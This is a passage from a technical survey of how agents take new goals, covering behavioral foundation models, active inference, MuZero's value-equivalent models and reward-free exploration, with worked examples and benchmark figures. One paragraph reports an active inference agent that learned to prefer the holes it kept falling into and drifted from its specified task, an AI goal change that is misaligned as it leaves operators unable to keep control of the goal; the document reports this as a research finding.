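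In simulation, BFM-Zero was about 2% worse at tracking, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at maximising rewards than an idealised model that had full information and unvaried physics. The researchers attribute part of the 26% gap to sparse rewards, which leave little room for error. They also suspect the calculation of the task vector, which uses a small random sample of states. For one reward function, a few repetitions of that calculation led to very poor behaviour, so the same model can respond well or badly to the same reward depending on which states are sampled.

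The task vector can also compensate for a change in the world. After the researchers attached a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso, the usual vector for standing on one leg led to a collision within 5 seconds. They searched for a better vector without changing the networks, and the robot then balanced for more than 15 seconds.

### Rewards outside the span of the features

A model with d features can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of those features, called their span. Suppose the corridor agent has two features, one that equals 1 in cells 1 and 2 and another that equals 1 in cells 3, 4 and 5. For a reward of 1 in cell 1, the closest available reward is 0.5 in both cell 1 and cell 2. A reward of 1 in cell 2 produces the same task vector, so the agent cannot distinguish the two goals.

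More features enlarge the span but make learning harder. Di Ventura and colleagues measured this in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, small enough to compute every error exactly. Adding features helped methods based on successor features represent rewards more accurately, but it increased the error in the learned tallies for methods that use one network for all task vectors. No method avoided error. Forward-backward models have no separate error from fitting the reward, but compressing the tally into d numbers makes them less accurate.

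A reward outside the span also makes z harder to choose. The usual method is least squares, which minimises the total squared difference between the true rewards and the rewards that z represents. Meta Motivo's average gives the same answer for its features. Tu, Chiang and colleagues point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) that the best fit may not give the best behaviour, since common states can outweigh the rare ones that matter most.

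A model with one feature shows how badly this can go. Suppose the sample contains 80 states where the feature is −1 and the reward is 0.3, and 10 states where the feature is 1 and the reward is 1. The least-squares weight is

z = (80 × −1 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 × 1) / 90 ≈ −0.16

Because z is negative, the policy goes to the common states with a reward of 0.3 and avoids the rare ones with a reward of 1. Any positive z would have sent the policy to the better states, despite fitting the sample less closely.

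Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares answer and adjust it so that states with high true rewards have higher represented rewards than other states. The adjustment takes under two seconds and leaves the trained networks unchanged. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, it raised the success rate, averaged over five kinds of features, from 28.7% to 35.1%. It also improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks for a model with the type of features Meta Motivo uses.

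Their test of HILP in a maze separates errors in z from gaps in the features. Least squares succeeded in 74.3% of attempts with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500. The adjusted vectors succeeded in 87.7% and 79.6%, respectively. The 500-feature model still contained a good policy for the goal, but least squares had picked a worse one.

### Features from a simpler world model

Forward-backward training is complicated because the features, tallies and policies all change together. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler way to get the features. Its method, RLDP, trains a goal-independent world model much like PLDM's and uses the encoder's outputs as the features.

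Prediction alone made the features of different states increasingly similar, which narrows the span. The researchers added a penalty that keeps the features distinct:

penalty = ‖E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I‖²

The matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty is smallest when the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. They then froze the features and trained the tallies and policies on top of them.

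With 512 features each, RLDP had a higher average return than the forward-backward method on 9 of 16 simulated control tasks. For example, RLDP scored 733 against 567 when a four-legged robot had to jump, but 493 against 977 when a two-legged walker had to flip. It was competitive overall on the 45 humanoid tasks. It outperformed all the other methods on five of six datasets that covered few situations.

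Jajoo and colleagues attribute RLDP's advantage on narrow data to how it learns features. RLDP predicts only the results of recorded actions, while methods that learn features from tallies have to estimate the results of actions the data may not contain. Its success also shows that a world model can serve many goals without a planner, though the agent needs a further stage of training to learn policies for invented rewards.

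### Rewards that appear only after acting

To compute a task vector, the user needs to know the rewards of many sampled states in advance. That is impossible if the reward is a person's approval or the future price of electricity. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) let the agent discover the reward by trying different task vectors.

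After each step, their program fits an estimate ẑ to the rewards observed so far. It also keeps a matrix V that records how thoroughly the agent has explored each combination of features. It then chooses the next task vector by maximising

ψ(s, z)·ẑ + √β × ‖ψ(s, z)‖_V⁻¹

Here ψ(s, z) is the tally of features that the policy for z is expected to visit. The left-hand term is the return predicted by the current estimate. The right-hand term is a bonus for visiting features the agent knows little about, and β sets its size. The agent takes one action, observes the reward and repeats the calculation.

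The existing policies thus give the agent purposeful ways to explore, which a newly trained agent would lack. Bagot and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 81 cells, where the agent balanced exploring with collecting reward. They found that optimising z by gradient descent was unstable, so they chose among random vectors instead. That may be harder with the hundreds of features a humanoid needs. The agent also explores only the differences that its features capture.

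### A controller with no features for doors or cubes

Some goals depend on things that the backward network cannot observe. BFM-Zero's network receives the robot's joint positions and velocities and the positions, orientations and velocities of its body parts. If two situations differ only in whether a door is open, its output is the same for both, so no reward for opening the door can produce a suitable task vector, however many states the user samples. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood et al., 2026) identified this limit for tasks involving doors, cubes, shutters and contact forces. Meta Motivo has the same limitation because it also observes only its own body.

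They nevertheless got the unchanged controller to perform such tasks. People specified each task as a sequence of physical effects, such as gripping a cube, lifting it and pressing a door handle with it. A search program then proposed small changes to the robot's joints and used the policy's derivatives to find task vectors that would produce roughly those changes. It tested 1,024 candidates at a time in a simulator that included the objects, briefly executed the best one, and then searched again.

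The simulated robot carried the cube to the door and opened it in all ten runs. It lifted a shutter and passed under it in seven of ten, and crossed a hurdle in three of ten. Searching directly among task vectors succeeded in six, none and one of ten runs on the same three tasks, respectively. When Swaminathan and colleagues allowed retries and tested candidates under varied physics, their method completed all 30 runs.

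BFM-Zero could therefore already coordinate its body well enough to open a door, but no reward prompt could specify that task. The search compensated for this gap in the features but reintroduced planning, which required a simulator with full access to the objects. A successful search for the door task took about a minute.

### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Some goals cannot be expressed by any reward function, so even perfect features would leave them out. The total reward adds up separate contributions from each visit to a state, so it cannot directly reward an even spread of visits. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give an example with one state and two actions, where the goal is to use both actions equally often. If one action earns more reward, the agent chooses it every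 time. If both earn the same, every mixture is equally good, so nothing makes the agent choose an even one. A standard forward-backward model may therefore contain no suitable policy.

Their version, Soft FB, adds a bonus for randomness during training. The length of the task vector controls how random the policy is, from completely random at zero to nearly deterministic as the length approaches one. Bagatella and colleagues proved that, if the model learns its tallies and policies exactly, the family of policies contains a nearly optimal one for any goal that is a smooth function of the visit tally. Such goals include exploring evenly and matching the pattern of visits in a demonstration. The proof doesn't give a formula for the task vector, so the program has to search for it once it is given a goal.

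A single task vector still can't specify a goal that depends on order, such as reaching cell 1 only after visiting cell 5, because the tally doesn't record the sequence of visits. Someone would have to switch the task vector partway through. The corridor agent with the transition table had the same limitation.

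## Active inference agents that store their goals as expectations

PLDM takes a new goal as a cost function, and Meta Motivo takes one as a reward. An active inference agent takes a goal as a probability distribution over outcomes, called its prior preferences. If these preferences assign a warm reading a probability of 0.9, the agent looks for actions that make warm readings about 90% likely. Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed active inference as a theory of perception and action in the brain, and researchers have since built artificial agents based on it.

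In active inference, a goal has the same mathematical form as a prediction. Editing one table of probabilities can change the goal, but some researchers doubt that goals and beliefs of the same form can be cleanly separated.

### Four tables

An active inference agent usually can't observe the state of the world directly. It has a generative model, which describes how hidden states produce observations. When the states and observations form finite lists, the model and the goal fit into four tables:

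- The *likelihood* P(o | s) gives the probability of each observation o in each state s.
- The *transition table* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, like the corridor agent's table.
- The *initial table* gives the probability of starting in each state.
- The *preferences* P(o | C) give the probability that the goal assigns to each observation. The letter C stands for the goal.

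*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains that a "belief" in this literature means a probability distribution. A preference can therefore count as a belief even if the agent has no evidence that it will be satisfied.

To work out where it is, the agent combines the first three tables with its observations. Exact calculation is often too slow, so it adjusts an approximate answer to minimise a quantity called variational free energy, which is lowest when the approximation matches the exact answer. To decide what to do, it forecasts the results of each available plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and prefers plans with low *expected free energy*:

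G(plan) = D_KL[Q(o | plan) ‖ P(o | C)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Q(o | plan) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe. The first term, the *risk*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast and the preferences:

D_KL = Σ Q(o | plan) × ln(Q(o | plan) / P(o | C))

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. The second term, the *ambiguity*, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe once it is in a given state. The same quantity can also be written as

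G(plan) = −(expected information gain about the state) − E[ln P(o | C)]

so a plan scores well if it leads to preferred outcomes or if it tells the agent something about the world. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls these two benefits instrumental value and epistemic value.

### Two plans and two outcomes

Suppose an agent can go to a study or a cellar, and its thermometer reads either "warm" or "cold". The reading is warm 80% of the time in the study and 20% of the time in the cellar. The agent knows which room each plan leads to, and its preferences are 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. For the study,

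risk = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 0.04

ambiguity = −0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

The total is 0.54. The same calculation for the cellar gives a risk of 1.36 and a total of 1.86, so the agent favours the study. If someone now changes the preferences to 0.1 for warm and 0.9 for cold, the totals trade places:

| Plan | Ambiguity | G if the goal is warmth | G if the goal is cold |
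|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the study | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.86 |
| Go to the cellar | 0.50 | 1.86 | 0.54 |

The forecasts and the ambiguity are the same under both goals, so the agent only has to recompute the risk. It then chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(−G), where G is the plan's risk plus its ambiguity. In this example, it chooses the better plan 79% of the time. An extra parameter can make it favor the better plan more or less strongly.

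Exponentiating the rewards and scaling the results to add up to one converts a reward function into preferences, but the resulting agent may not maximise reward. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) note in *Active inference* that matching a distribution is a different aim from spending all one's time in the best state. Suppose the preferences are 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold, and the thermometer is now perfectly reliable, so ambiguity is zero. A plan that leads to a warm room four times in five matches the preferences exactly and has G = 0. A plan that is certain to reach a warm room has G = ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.22. The agent therefore favours the uncertain plan, whereas an agent that maximised a reward for warmth would take the certain one.

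Evaluating every plan also takes much more computation as plans get longer. With four actions, there are 256 plans of four moves and more than a billion plans of 15 moves. Programs therefore drop implausible plans early or use a more efficient search.

### Moving the Frisbee on a frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning in a three-by-three grid version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment. The agent starts in one corner and has up to 15 steps to find a Frisbee. The Frisbee is in cell 6 and a hole is in cell 8, or the other way round. Reaching the Frisbee scores 100, and the episode ends when the agent enters either cell.

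The active inference agent's model has 18 hidden states, one for each combination of nine positions and two "contexts" (the two possible layouts). The agent observes its position and a score that is positive, negative or neutral. Its preferences make a positive score e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as a negative one. The agent started with accurate tables but did not know which context it was in.

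They compared it with three reinforcement learning agents. Two used Q-learning, which stores Q-values and updates them from experience. One acted at random 10% of the time, while the other began with random actions and gradually stopped exploring. The third was a Bayesian model-based agent, which counted evidence for where moves lead and where rewards lie. For each episode, it drew 50 possible worlds consistent with those counts, solved each one and averaged the resulting Q-values. They also tested an active inference agent with no preferences. Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated the test 200 times.

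| Agent | Average score, fixed layout | Average score, Frisbee and hole swapped five times |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, decreasing exploration | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian model-based | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

After the first swap, the reinforcement learning agents did badly for about 40 episodes. The Bayesian agent took longer to recover each time, because it had accumulated more evidence for the old arrangement. The active inference agent recovered after one episode. It could receive a negative score at cell 6 only in the other context, so it could infer from one bad result that the layout had changed. Losing one episode at each of five swaps lowered its score by one point out of 100, which is nearly all the difference between its two scores.

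This result is weaker evidence about retargeting than it first appears, because the swap changed the Frisbee's location but not the active inference agent's goal, which was always a positive score. The swap amounts to a new reward function for a Q-learning agent that stores values for positions, but for the active inference agent it is a change in the world that its model already had a variable for.

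### Experiments that changed the preferences

Other experiments in the same study changed the agents' preferences. Without preferences, the active inference agent reached the Frisbee and the hole equally often, because finding either one reveals where the other is. Sajid and colleagues also varied the rewards for the Frisbee, the hole and ordinary cells, and gave the active inference agent matching preferences. Whenever the Frisbee had a positive value, the Bayesian agent and the active inference agent both scored above 99 and took about three moves. When only the hole had a value, which was negative, every agent avoided both the hole and the Frisbee until time ran out.

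These tests show that different preferences produce different behaviour from the same kind of model. They don't include an agent that pursues one preference for hundreds of episodes and then receives another, which would be the closest equivalent of the outcome devaluation test. The equations imply that such an agent would change its behaviour immediately if its tables were accurate.

In a final experiment, the agents learned their own preferences by counting the outcomes they experienced. An agent that repeatedly fell into the hole came to prefer holes, and in one version it went straight there after five trials. The researchers consider this a success in active inference terms because the agent settles into consistent behaviour, but they accept that such "ulterior motives" are undesirable if someone wants a specified task done. An operator who wants to keep control of the goal would have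 to turn this learning off.

### Active inference or just a better model?

The Bayesian agent also had a model but scored slightly below the Q-learning agents when the layout changed, so having a model was not enough to do well. The active inference agent's advantage came largely from knowing that exactly two layouts existed and that the world could switch between them. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with an explicit context variable might do equally well. The active inference and Bayesian agents had nearly identical results when neither needed such a variable.

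The information-gain term may itself improve performance. Sajid and colleagues cite an earlier study in which active inference agents playing the video game Doom did better than otherwise similar agents without the term. But reinforcement learning agents can also receive bonuses for exploring.

Other papers report similar results. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (Barp, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2022) reports that active inference generally performs at least as well as established methods in simple environments, and better when the context switches or observations are ambiguous. It also reports that nobody has scaled active inference to complex problems to the same extent as reinforcement learning. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference often matches classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks,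 and most practical active inference agents learn a world model and plan with it. Planning with a learned world model is enough to explain why these agents can take new goals, since PLDM does so with no free energy in its planner.

### How the goal affects what the agent learns

The FrozenLake agent was given its tables. An agent that has to learn them gathers its data while pursuing some goal, so the goal can affect the model even if the two are stored separately. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tests this in another three-by-three grid. The agents could see their position but didn't know where their actions led. They started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed.

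The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. *Hard* preferences put nearly all the probability on one cell, while *soft* preferences spread it over several cells according to their distance from the target. *Shaped* preferences change at every step, marking out a route, while *unshaped* preferences specify only the final goal. Ten agents of each of the four kinds played 200 episodes.

All the agents with hard, shaped preferences succeeded in every episode from the eighth onward. The success rate of agents with soft, shaped preferences sometimes fell below 100%. The unshaped agents learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering to at least 60% in most later episodes.

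The fall occurs because the risk term can penalize a known route through wrong cells more than a plan whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the preferences give the target cell a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. If the agent knows that a plan puts it in a particular wrong cell at some step, the risk at that step is ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6. If it has no idea where the plan leads, it spreads its forecast evenly over the nine cells, and the risk at each step is 1.9. A familiar four-move route that passes through three wrong cells before reaching the target has a total risk of about 3 × 4.6 + 0.1 = 13.9. A four-move plan that the agent has never tried totals 4 × 1.9 = 7.6, so it looks better. Hard shaping removes the problem because every step of the correct route matches that step's preferences.

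Shaped agents also learned less, because they settled on one route and explored little of the rest of the grid. The unshaped agents made more mistakes, but they discovered all six routes and learned more of the transition table. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this could make them more robust if something blocked a route. They didn't test a new target, but the same reasoning applies there. An agent that knows only one route has little knowledge it can use to plan a path if its preferences move to a cell off that route.

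Shaped preferences allow one kind of goal that a single task vector can't express. For example, the corridor agent could visit cell 5 and then cell 1 if its preferences favoured cell 5 at step 2 and cell 1 at step 6, but the designer has to supply these times. Torresan and colleagues compare writing preferences to designing a reward function, which has the same difficulties. The agent still can't be given goals about anything missing from its lists of states and observations.

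### The case that goals and beliefs are entangled

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compared active inference with control as inference, a closely related approach from reinforcement learning. Control as inference leaves the predictive model unchanged and adds a variable for whether each step was "optimal", with a probability that depends on the reward. The agent then infers which actions it would have taken if every step were optimal. Active inference, in their formulation, replaces the model's probabilities for future observations with ones biased towards what the agent wants. Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference strictly separates the model from the goal, while active inference mixes them.

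*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes the agent as having a biased model of the future. It repeats a comparison with a "crooked scientist" who looks for evidence to support a favoured hypothesis. If the agent used a single distribution for both predictions and preferences, changing its goal would also change what it expected to happen.

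In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit (2018) argues that human motivations affect the world only through layers of predictive models that are full of other beliefs, so the motivations and beliefs can hardly be separated. Kulveit gives the example of a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may act in ways that bring failure about because that makes the prediction come true. An observer couldn't tell from the behaviour whether the person wanted to fail or only expected to. Kulveit adds that a person's values may be undefined in situations that their models don't cover.

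Kulveit presents this as a best guess, and in the comments puts a 0.6 credence on active inference being a basic design principle of the mind. A commenter objected that some versions of active inference reproduce ordinary expected-utility planning exactly, so the framework by itself doesn't predict self-defeating behaviour. The commenter proposed a test: give an animal falsely poor feedback about its progress towards a goal, then accurate feedback. An animal that cared about confirming its predictions might first go back to where it had thought it was.

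Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a goal as a model of how an agent wants the world to be, the same type of thing as a model of how the world is. Ngo contrasts this with a utility function, which assigns a number to any possible world but usually depends on simple features. An architect's idea of a great cathedral, for example, includes how its parts fit together but may give no sensible score to most other buildings. Ngo also suggests that people choose goals that suit their view of themselves and avoid evidence against that view, in which case their goals affect which beliefs they form.

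Ngo calls the idea inchoate and doesn't claim that goals and beliefs are inseparable. Two models of the same type can still be separate objects. But if goals are this detailed, replacing one means building another detailed model, which is much harder than changing a few probabilities.

### Behaviour does not reveal the division

A mathematical result supports part of Kulveit's argument and extends it beyond active inference. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) shows that an agent's probabilities and values can be changed together without changing its choices. One way is to multiply each outcome's probability by 1 + u, where u is its value, rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and divide each value by 1 + u.

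Suppose a bad outcome is worth 1 and a good one 3. Plan A gives the good outcome with probability 1/2 and plan B with probability 1/5, so the original agent's expected values are 2 and 1.4. The changed agent values the outcomes at 0.5 and 0.75 and expects the good one with probability 2/3 under plan A and 1/3 under plan B, so its expected values are 0.67 and 0.58. Both agents choose A, and they would also agree on any other pair of plans, so an observer can't tell from their choices which has the more optimistic beliefs and which cares more about the outcome.

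This is a problem for anyone inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. It is less so for an engineer who can inspect and edit the agent's preference table, because the two agents store different numbers there.

### Preferences that the likelihood rules out

Even with separate tables, the model can restrict which goals make sense. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give an example with two states and two observations. The first observation appears 60% of the time in state 1 and 40% of the time in state 2. Suppose the goal is to see it 80% of the time. If x is the preferred probability of being in state 1, then

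0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

which gives x = 2. The preferred probability of state 2 would have to be −1. No mixture of the two states can produce the first observation more than 60% or less than 40% of the time, so only preferences in that range correspond to any preference over states. If the agent later learns a different likelihood, the range changes too.

The restriction applies when the agent needs consistent preferences over both states and observations. An agent that uses only preferences over observations can still plan. In this example, the risk is about 0.10 in state 1 and 0.38 in state 2, so the agent heads for state 1 even though it can't fully satisfy its preferences. Preferences over states are always valid, and preferences over observations are also valid when each state produces a distinct observation.

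Champion and colleagues consider it safer to define goals in terms of states. In agents that use neural networks, however, the states are learned codes that people may not be able to interpret. Observations are easier to specify, but Mazzaglia and colleagues note that they are hard to match when they are detailed images. Users of PLDM and related planners face a similar choice between goal images and labelled coordinates.

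### What defenders can reply

Defenders of separability can answer that much of the dispute comes from notation. Older papers wrote both the preferences and the model's predictions as P(o), and some treated them as the same thing. Champion and colleagues argue that the preferences are not part of the generative model. They use two distributions, a *forecast* of what will happen and a *target* for what should happen, and expected free energy compares the two. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) similarly adds preferred observations to its predictive model as a separate term. In the thermometer example, reversing the preferences left the agent's forecast for each room unchanged.

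This reply works for agents whose designers specify the target themselves and keep it separate from the forecast. A proposed safety architecture built on language-mediated active inference relies on this kind of separation. The reply doesn't cover agents that learn their preferences from experience, like the one that came to prefer holes, because their goals depend on where their past behaviour took them. It also doesn't answer Kulveit's claim about people, whose brains have no known preference table to edit.

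## MuZero, whose model was learned for one reward

In DeepMind's MuZero, a single reward determines what the model learns to predict, whereas PLDM's predictor and the active inference agent's transition table contain nothing about the goal. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero as an agent that plans without knowing the rules of its environment. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also outscored the best earlier agent with a learned model in all 57 Atari video games it played. These results are the best evidence for letting the goal determine what a model learns.

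### Predicting only what the planner needs

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

s⁰ = h(past observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The *representation network* h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The *dynamics network* g takes a hidden state and an action and computes the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The *prediction network* f takes a hidden state and computes a policy p, which gives each move a probability, and a value v, which estimates the total of later rewards.

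To choose a move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures:

1. From the current hidden state, it repeatedly follows the action with the highest score until it reaches one it hasn't tried. The score is Q(s, a) + c × p(a) × √(visits to s) / (1 + visits to a), where Q is the average value found so far after that action and c is a weight.
2. The dynamics network computes the new hidden state and reward, and the prediction network adds a policy and a value.
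3. The program uses this value to update the averages along the path.
4. After 800 rounds in board games, or 50 in Atari, it picks a move, favouring those it visited most.

The second part of the score steers the search towards moves that the policy favours and moves it has rarely tried.

During training, the program takes a stretch of a past game and runs g forward for five steps with the actions actually played. At each step it adds up three errors:

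loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error)

MuZero trains its model to predict the real reward, the later outcome of the game and the move probabilities that the search produced. No term in its loss compares the hidden state with a real position, whereas PLDM's loss compares every predicted state with an encoded picture. Schrittwieser and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the model doesn't have to store details that are irrelevant to planning.

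### Two worlds with the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state. Looking one step ahead with a model gives the *Bellman update*:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

where the policy supplies the action a and the model supplies the reward and the next state s′. Write T for the update under one model and T̃ for the update under another. The two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

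T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose a button opens one of three rooms, and the current reward makes the red room worth 0, the green room 5 and the blue room 10. In one world, the button always opens the green room. In the other, it opens the red or the blue room with equal probability. Pressing the button earns nothing in itself, and the discount factor is 0.9, so its value is:

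always green: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

red or blue: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.5

Under the old reward, a planner that maximises expected reward makes the same choice with either model. If a new reward makes the green room worth 10 and the others worth nothing, pressing the button is worth 9 in the always-green world and 0 in the red-or-blue world. An agent in the red-or-blue world could have learned the always-green model without losing any of the old reward, but with the new reward it would press the button and receive nothing.

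MuZero's kind of training can even favour this mistake. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses comparing the value of a predicted state with the value of a real one penalise random models for the variance of their predicted values. In the red-or-blue world, the always-green model is wrong by 5 every time, so its average squared error is 25. The correct model predicts red or blue at random and is wrong by 10 half the time, so its average squared error is 50. The paper's correction subtracts the variance, which is 25 for the correct model and 0 for the always-green one, so both models get the same score.

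They also proved that a deterministic model can give correct one-step values in a random world. This supports MuZero's original design, in which g always predicts a single next state, but it doesn't guarantee correct values for rewards not used in training.

Adding policies and functions to the two sets leaves fewer equivalent models, and eventually only the true one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) argues that training on several goals can remove the ambiguity for this reason.

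Grimm and colleagues consider the ambiguity useful because an agent with limited memory can choose the simplest of the equivalent models. They proved that the model with the most accurate predictions overall may get the relevant values wrong even when another model of the same size gets them right. They then trained models of restricted size either for accurate prediction or for value equivalence. In a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling ball, training for value equivalence led to better policies at every size, especially the smallest. They scored all the policies on the reward that the agent had trained for.

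### What the model contains

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's training produces a value-equivalent model. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks out bricks. For many sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment gave.

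When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the model's predictions were very accurate over short sequences, but the error grew as sequences approached the five or ten steps used in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the others, and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models saved early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later.

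In a final experiment, He and colleagues made the search give every action equal weight instead of following the learned policy. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. This search had some success in the pole task, though much less than with the true simulator, and failed completely in the other two. When the policy guided the search again, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout. They concluded that the policy keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

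The experiments used small tasks and a plain version of MuZero, and the reward never changed. But a new goal usually requires actions that the old policy rarely chose, and the errors were largest for those actions.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures were mostly correct a few steps ahead but blurred by step 20. The Atari pictures were worse, and in Breakout the ball was missing. Illegal moves and positions from early in training also gave poor pictures.

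The extra network's loss also shaped these hidden states, so those of an ordinary MuZero agent may retain less information. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained a similar network without letting it affect the model. In the game Chaser, they could recover the character's exact position from the current hidden state but not from the one predicted five steps ahead.

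MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search averages many value estimates. Guei and colleagues found that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel in Go, where longer searches improved play. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, play got worse once the search ran to thousands of rounds. An inaccurate model can be good enough for the reward it was trained on, at least in some games.

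### Giving MuZero a different goal

Suppose someone applied the sign reversal from PLDM's chase test to the values of a MuZero agent trained to win at Go, to make it try to lose. The reversed value of a position would still be based on the agent playing to win from there. The policy would still steer the search towards strong moves, which is also a problem for proposals to redirect a chess engine's search. The model would probably be least accurate for the bad moves that the agent now needs.

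MuZero would have to relearn its value and policy for a new goal, even though the rules of Go had not changed. If the new goal depended on something that never affected who won, the hidden state might not encode it. The representation and dynamics networks would then need further training too.

Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on new rewards in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on ten tasks, then measured success on other tasks before and after further training:

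| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no further training | New tasks, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |

After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded at 77.2% of them and 17.7% of new ones. Anand and colleagues suggest that its data covered mainly what the training tasks required, and that the model may over-represent features important to those tasks. But the agent also had to work out what each new task was, so its low score on new tasks doesn't show how well it would have planned if given the new reward function.

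### The cost of exploring for every reward

An agent that is to serve any goal must also gather data about parts of the world that its current goal gives it no reason to visit. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much more experience this takes. In their setting, the agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a good policy without further experience. Their method has four steps:

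1. For each state, the program sets a temporary reward for reaching it and learns policies that get there. States that are almost impossible to reach can be ignored, because they barely affect any total.
2. It picks among these policies at random and records where each action leads.
3. It turns the counts into an estimated transition table.
4. When a reward function arrives, an ordinary planner computes a policy from the table.

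Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best possible total reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes required is

one known reward: S × A × H² / ε²

any reward: at least S² × A × H² / ε²

Their method comes close to the second figure, but with a higher power of H. Goal independence therefore multiplies the experience required by about S, which is 10,000 for a maze of 10,000 cells.

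The extra factor arises because an agent that must be ready for any reward needs the probability of each room behind the button separately, and in the worst case an action can lead to almost any state. To value the button under one known reward, the agent needs only the average value of what lies behind it. In a world without randomness, like the corridor, trying each action once in each cell reveals the whole table.

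The agent also needs fewer samples if it only has to prepare for a limited set of rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a method for a list of N possible rewards in which the number of samples grows with S × A × log N. Going from ten candidate rewards to a thousand would only triple that number.

Structure in the world can remove the extra factor. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies linear Markov decision processes, in which d known features determine the transition probabilities and rewards through weighted sums. In this setting, both reward-free exploration and learning for one reward require experience that grows with d², although the proven bounds still differ in H. The worst-case extra factor thus applies to an agent that must learn each state separately. An agent with suitable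 features may need little extra experience, but it must first learn those features or be given them.

### Worlds too large to model

More experience doesn't help an agent that lacks the capacity to store what it learns. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which says that an agent is often orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can't represent the right action for every state. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) suggests this will remain true as computers grow, because an agent that is part of its environment always has less capacity than the whole. If the agent has to leave things out, the reward is an obvious guide to what it should keep.

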